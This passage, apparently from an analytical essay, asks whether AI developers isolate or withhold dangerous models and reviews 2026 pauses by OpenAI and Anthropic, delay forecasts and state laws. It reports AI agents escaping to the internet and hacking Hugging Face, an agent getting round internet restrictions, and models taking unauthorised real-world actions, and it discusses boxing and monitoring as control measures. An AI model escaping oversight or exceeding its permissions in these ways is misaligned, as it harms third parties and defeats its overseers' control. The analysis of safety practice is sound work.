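| 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.375 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The doubtful reader already accepts the old argument, so news about developers barely changes their estimate of the total risk. The same news raises the trusting reader's estimate from 8.5% to 33%. The new premise therefore helps most in persuading people who didn't accept the old argument. It won't persuade someone who thinks AI would be harmless even in careless hands, because they would replace the 0.4 with a number close to zero.

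P(C) has to cover everyone who could build a dangerous AI. For the 21 independent teams, each 95% likely to withhold a model, the probability that all of them would do so was only about 0.34. With that value for P(C), the trusting reader's overall risk is about 28%.

### Easier to check, but quicker to date

The revised argument improves on the earlier one because people can check it against events. Anyone can find out whether a company has connected its latest model to customers' email, and the same evidence can prove either a sceptic or a worried explainer wrong. The earlier argument relied on a scenario that nobody could observe in 2002 or can observe now, in which a superintelligence talks its way out of a sealed room.

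The new premise also suggests different remedies. If superintelligence is too clever for its box, the obvious response is to research better boxes, or AI that doesn't need one. But better boxes won't help much if developers leave them unused because they cost money, unless somebody changes the incentives. Agreements between companies, legal liability and regulation therefore become central. Older explainers could leave politics out. Alexander's FAQ, for example, ended mainly with questions for mathematicians and philosophers.

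The disadvantage is that the argument now depends on how particular companies behave. They can change their behaviour within months, whereas Alexander's point about the cancer drug will be as good in 2040 as it was in 2016. "They won't" was a flat prediction about all developers, and every company that isolates or withholds a model makes it look less accurate. A writer could reasonably reply that only the least careful developer matters, but this makes the prediction much harder to refute, since there may always be a less careful developer somewhere. Explainers who rely on this reply should specify what would change their minds, such as every company within a year of the frontier keeping its most capable models off the internet.

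The evidence is also limited. Companies connected chatbots to the internet when they thought the chatbots were too weak to do much harm, and most of them were right. They might not do the same with a system they considered dangerous. Carlsmith himself expected caution to increase with the stakes. The best answer to this objection is that a dangerous system may not look dangerous. If each model is slightly more capable than the last and passes its tests, a company may never see an obvious point at which to become more cautious, and meanwhile its customers will come to depend on the models' internet access.

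Predicting carelessness could encourage it, because a developer who reads in every introduction to AI risk that its rivals will never be careful has less reason to be careful itself. MIRI and Aguirre partly avoid this problem by not only describing the race but also telling readers how governments could stop it.

### Whether explainers talked developers out of isolation

After OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023, some commenters on Mowshowitz's post *GPT-4 Plugs In* argued that the older explainers had already influenced developers for the worse. One of them, Lone Pine, wrote a short satirical history. In it, Yudkowsky warned that AI would kill everyone, and technological optimists suggested putting it in a box. He explained, correctly in Lone Pine's view, that a box would not work. Twenty years later the optimists agreed and didn't bother with boxes, which astonished the people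 who had persuaded them. Lone Pine found it strange to complain that something had not happened "when no one ever said 'this needs to happen.'" Lone Pine thought a strong campaign for isolation might have delayed the plugins by a year or two, or indefinitely, but admitted that nobody could know.

The year before, another commenter had proposed that developers train an AI on data with no information about humans or computers, keep it in a closed simulation, and wipe its memory as often as necessary. They would sell only products, such as games and works of art, that people could check for hidden dangers, and safety researchers could study the AI in the meantime. According to this commenter, people worried about AI replied that the plan might gain a little time but would fail against an extremely superhuman AI, so it was better not to try. A few months later, they thought the plan sounded reasonable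 compared with what companies were doing.

A third commenter blamed Yudkowsky's habit of treating any imperfect security measure as worthless. Such a measure could still slow things down, limit the damage or give an early warning.

The complaint identifies a real mistake in reasoning. Yudkowsky and Alexander argued that a box would not hold a *superintelligence*, which is weak evidence about whether a box would hold GPT-4, or whichever model first becomes moderately dangerous. In an earlier forum discussion, one participant compared isolation to a handicap in chess. He said the program Stockfish would beat him a hundred times in a row even without its queen, but he could usually win if it also lost its rooks. Taking away an AI's easiest routes to the outside world might similarly lead to a warning instead of a disaster.

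Some people did recommend isolation. Chalmers had advised developers to keep early, weaker systems in simulations. In the same discussion as the chess comparison, a participant replied that people broadly agreed a box would not hold for long as AI improved, but had never agreed that it wasn't worth using in the meantime. He thought it could gain a few months, or maybe even years, and favoured keeping AIs off the internet. These views appeared mostly in academic papers and comment threads. A newcomer who read the FAQ would have learned several reasons why isolation fails, but not that developers should try it anyway.

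Explainers also probably had little influence on the companies. The commenter who called the neglect of isolation the alignment community's largest failure conceded that OpenAI and its rivals would probably have resisted isolation, because they wanted the most capable products they could get. OpenAI described the limits on its plugins as a trade-off between safety and usefulness, and a company would be expected to think that way whether or not it had read Yudkowsky. The WebGPT paper cited Bostrom as a reason to be more careful about giving capable models access to the web. If his book affected the researchers' decision at all, its effect was the opposite of the one Lone Pine described.

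Outside pressure might still have achieved something modest. In the earlier discussion, one participant suggested asking companies to run their models inside virtual machines, allow only requests that read web pages, and explain publicly how they knew nothing could leak out. None of this would have stopped OpenAI from selling a useful chatbot, and even without a campaign, the company restricted its own browser to reading pages. A campaign might have kept that limit for longer or extended it to other companies' plugins. It might also have persuaded OpenAI to take its training off the live web before the incidents of 2026.

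So the explainers probably did not cause developers to abandon isolation, but they did little to encourage it. The rewritten page from If Anyone Builds It says that developers won't use a box and that it wouldn't work if they did, but never suggests that they ought to use one while their systems are still weak enough for it to hold. This is consistent with the book's call for everyone to stop building such systems. But the page leaves out a precaution that companies could take now, which matters to readers who think a worldwide halt is unlikely.

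## When developers held back in 2026

Developers may have released the early chatbots so freely only because the chatbots were weak. If so, the assumption of caution applied to a later period, when systems would become dangerous and developers would begin to isolate, restrict and withhold them. Anthropic's chief executive made roughly this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 (Amodei, 2026). He recalled that people had proposed slowing AI down in 2023, which he thought "made little sense back then" because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and had little ability to deceive, cheat or hack. Using them to study alignment, the problem of making an AI behave as people intend, was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, researchers could learn a lot from the models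 and had good reason to fear them.

This defence is stronger than LeCun's or Pinker's because it acknowledges what companies did after 2022. It holds that they were careless with ChatGPT's plugins and Bard's hurried launch because those systems didn't need strict handling. It also makes a prediction that the events of 2026 can test. Developers should hold back when they find that a system is dangerous, ideally before anything has gone wrong, and should keep holding back even if they lose money or their lead.

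OpenAI and Anthropic held back at least seven times that year.

| When (2026) | What the developer held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: general release of Mythos | Its finding that the model was unusually good at finding software flaws |
| July | OpenAI: staff access to a model for long tasks | Failures during internal use |
| Summer | Anthropic: training in some environments | Unauthorised actions by its models |
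| August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | The break-in at Hugging Face, and signs that a new model was dangerous |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | An AI agent got around internet restrictions |
| Late September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' concerns about the model |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |

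In four of the seven cases, something had already gone wrong.

### Mythos

Anthropic's decision to limit access to its Mythos model best fits the assumption that developers would deploy powerful AI cautiously. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) says that by March Anthropic had "stumbled upon nation-state-level hacking ability" in the model. It describes Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April, as an attempt to forestall a cybersecurity crisis. Only selected organisations could use Mythos. According to Scientific American, the company's stated reason for withholding it from the general public was that it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities.

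Anthropic found a danger and restricted access before anyone had misused the model, much as LeCun said engineers would. Anthropic already had a large business selling models, so it had more to lose by restricting access than OpenAI did with GPT-2.

Anthropic kept developing such models and had a successor, Mythos 5, by June. In November it went further than it had in April and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. By then the original restriction was losing some of its value, because the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Restricting access had given defenders a head start of several months, but it could not permanently prevent others from getting this level of hacking ability.

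### Astra

OpenAI also slowed down in the summer, and gave two reasons. One was the break-in at Hugging Face. The other was its conclusion on 7 August that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had already stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers immediately after the break-in, then restored these abilities one project at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run of this kind on hold. Under its new rules, if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they should stop the activity that caused it.

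These precautions were burdensome, and OpenAI took some of them because its own tests had pointed to a danger. But it did not hold Astra back for long. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that GPT-6 Astra had launched, and that demand was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. This was at most five weeks after OpenAI decided that the model might be critically dangerous.

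OpenAI had spent those weeks strengthening its monitoring and isolation, so the quick release does not prove that it was careless. Still, the episode shows that a finding of serious danger may delay a release by only a few weeks. Someone who reads in an old explainer that developers would withhold a dangerous AI probably imagines a longer wait.

OpenAI was firmer with the next version. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported on 28 September that the company was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this ability against unauthorised behaviour. Customers pay for persistence, so OpenAI was giving up an improvement it could have sold, but it gave up less than it would have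 by delaying an entirely new model, because customers could still buy the previous Astra.

### Caution after accidents

The other pauses seem to show less foresight. According to Yudkowsky and his co-writers, who want all such development to stop, AI agents first broke loose inside OpenAI in May and quickly reached the internet. The agents became much more active there in June and began hacking other companies in July. OpenAI told the public at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that the events were worse than it had first implied. By this timeline, the slowdown OpenAI announced in August came about three months after the first escape.

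OpenAI can hardly have become careful about escapes it had not noticed. Its monitoring concentrated on internal use of frontier models and on the main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not cover some other training and testing with tools. This is a problem for the defence, because a developer that becomes careful when it sees danger will respond late whenever it sees the danger late, and a more capable model may be better at hiding what it is doing.

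Tests before deployment also missed failures in a model that OpenAI gave to some of its staff that summer. The model was trained to work on a problem for a long time, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. Limiting the model to internal use exposed fewer people to its mistakes, roughly as iterative deployment should, but OpenAI still learned of the failures only after they happened.

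OpenAI's September pause followed another failure to keep agents isolated. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot service. OpenAI also disclosed that agents had visited government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The pause lasted eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's paper *Managing frontier AI risk*.

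Anthropic also had incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that Mythos 5 acted in the real world against its instructions because it kept to its initial assumption that it was in a simulation. A test environment that accidentally gives an AI access to real computers is therefore dangerous in a way the old explainers did not discuss, since an AI that believes it is in a simulation may treat those computers as part of the test.

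Anthropic responded to unauthorized actions by Claude more cautiously than its public statements suggested. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had in fact slowed parts of its development and testing after the incidents. It had paused some training environments while it added live monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features.

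Roon, a popular AI commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the two companies' pauses but asked them to act next time "before there's any absurd loss of control events". Anthropic's November delay comes closest to meeting that request. Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident had caused it, and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for its model's weights before it began training.

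Even so, an accident had helped to change his mind. In his September essay he gave two reasons for slowing down, and one was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. Learning from a competitor's accident is better than waiting for one's own, but it works only if the first accident does little damage.

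### Rivals and internal use

When one developer pauses, its rivals can continue. In June, Anthropic said that a pause by a single laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that was missing (NewsTimes, 2026). The next month, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down together.

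Events mostly confirmed this. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, the month Anthropic had planned to start the training it put off. Amodei called six weeks a "very substantial" delay in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He still considered stopping development altogether infeasible and undesirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

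But the two leading developers responded to each other. Both slowed some of their work during the summer, and Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk had reacted favourably to Amodei's September proposals. This is more cooperation than the simplest race model predicts, although a favourable reaction does not commit a developer to act.

OpenAI evidently used Astra internally before releasing it, since the company began monitoring every use of the unreleased model with tools on 7 August. In November, Anthropic announced a limit on internal use, which Häggström (2026) quotes in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, but it may do so afterwards.

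Internal use matters a great deal because of Amodei's other reason for slowing down, *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI helps build a better one. He thought this had started across the industry and might outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. It happens in the developer's own research, so keeping a model from the public does not slow it. Early writers who imagined an AI in a sealed room assumed it would not be designing its successor there.

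### How six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's pretraining delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thought the group's model slightly underestimated this effect.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic postponed only pretraining, the long first stage of training, and did not stop its research. While they wait, researchers can keep looking for better training methods, with help from existing models. A run that starts in January can use what they find, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have and make up most of the lost time. The lasting loss is the extra help the new model would have given to research if it had arrived six weeks earlier.

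A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Six weeks is 42 days. Suppose the new model would have made research 6% faster during those weeks. Going without it would cost about

42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days

of progress. The 6% is invented to match the forecast, which comes from a much more detailed simulation, but it shows how a delay of six weeks in one part of the work can shrink to a few days overall.

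The same group found a similar weakness in the common limits on pretraining that Pachocki had proposed. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) pointed out that developers would keep discovering better methods that the limit stopped them from using in larger runs. A developer that later dropped the limit could apply all of these methods at once and catch up quickly. The group also thought it plausible that further training could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

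According to these forecasts, waiting before using each new model for research would delay progress much more, because researchers would have to work without the newest model during each wait. The table gives median delays, assuming developers keep to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
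| 14-day wait for each model | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

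Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures do not independently confirm Lifland's. They explain that during each wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, but they concluded that his proposals would not provide it, even with the longer wait of 60 to 90 days that he wants the law to require.

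Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. Lifland was more generous, calling the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and useful practice for Anthropic. His group would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, so it has reason to find voluntary measures inadequate. But its model gave quite different results for different measures, and the group did not dismiss them all.

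A forecast of dates also leaves out part of Anthropic's stated purpose for the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from training and running models to projects such as alignment. If the new model is better aligned and its weights are harder to steal, the delay will have done some good even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day they would have without it. It is much harder to estimate whether six weeks is enough to achieve this, and few of the details that would settle the question are likely to become public.

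The low figure also makes the delay weaker evidence that a developer will give up a lot for safety. Customers may wait six weeks longer for the next model, which could hurt Anthropic's sales, but the delay sets its research back very little.

### Danger and other motives

Concern about danger is the best-supported motive for restricting Mythos and for slowing work on Astra. Both companies named the ability that worried them, and AISI's later tests of Mythos 5 and its open rival suggest that the concern about hacking was not invented. In November, Anthropic also wanted better protection for its weights, which is a separate motive. A company would want that even if it thought the model was safe, because a thief would get an expensive product for free.

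Publicity is harder to rule out. *Scientific American* observed that Anthropic's call for a coordinated pause in June came days after it had confidentially filed to go public, and soon after investors had valued it at close to $1 trillion. Sceptics can see such warnings as a way to direct regulators' attention to the frontier while the company keeps racing towards it. Karpf added in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would especially appeal to the leading developer.

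According to a report relayed in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his talk of danger. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after his November essay, according to Reuters, cited in Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). A week earlier, they had fallen below their initial offering price. One morning's trading cannot show why people bought, and the essay covered more than the delay. Still, the rise suggests that a company can announce a short delay without investors punishing it, which would have surprised Google's managers in 2023.

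Siddiqui reports that Altman was considering a joint slowdown with rivals for safety reasons. OpenAI was also short of computing power when Astra became popular, which could have encouraged it to pause, since a paused training run leaves chips free for customers. But Siddiqui cites the shortage only as the reason OpenAI turned away new subscribers.

Pressure from governments and employees may have affected the timing. OpenAI announced the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra a day before AI executives met President Trump, when technology companies were facing new demands for accountability. Jain gave a technical reason for the delay, and the timing alone does not contradict it. Fortune reported that some people in the industry saw the summer's training pauses as a direct result of the employees' letter, while the companies attributed them to the incidents. Both explanations may be right, since an accident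 gives worried staff a much stronger argument.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gave a mixed verdict on Anthropic's claim that it had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He thought the company sometimes did the right thing even when this hurt it in the short term and sometimes didn't, and that at other times circumstances forced its decision in ways outsiders could not easily see. The assumption of caution doesn't require pure motives, but a developer that holds back for its own benefit may stop when the benefit disappears, whereas one that fears the system has a reason to continue.

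### What state laws require

Three American states have passed laws that require some of this caution. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

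These laws make it harder for a developer to hide its rules or its accidents, but they let the developer decide most of what the rules say. The developer chooses how dangerous a model must be before it is withheld, whether to sell access or publish the weights, and how long a pause should last. California's law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February. The fines are also small compared with the money at stake. For the smallest company that New York's law covers, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so embarrassment or a lawsuit may deter it more. Illinois's audits could make a bigger difference, because an outsider will examine the company instead of relying on its own account.

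OpenAI's documents also separate legal duties from voluntary choices. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* uses legal thresholds for computing power, while its Preparedness Framework covers the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The Critical level that led OpenAI to slow its work on Astra belongs to the Preparedness Framework, which the company can rewrite.

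Amodei's proposals for a federal law would remove some of developers' freedom to decide for themselves when to proceed. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the danger to the public was unacceptable. He wants the law to set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas. Because the government had no such power, OpenAI could resume training on 1 October once it was satisfied with its own safeguards.
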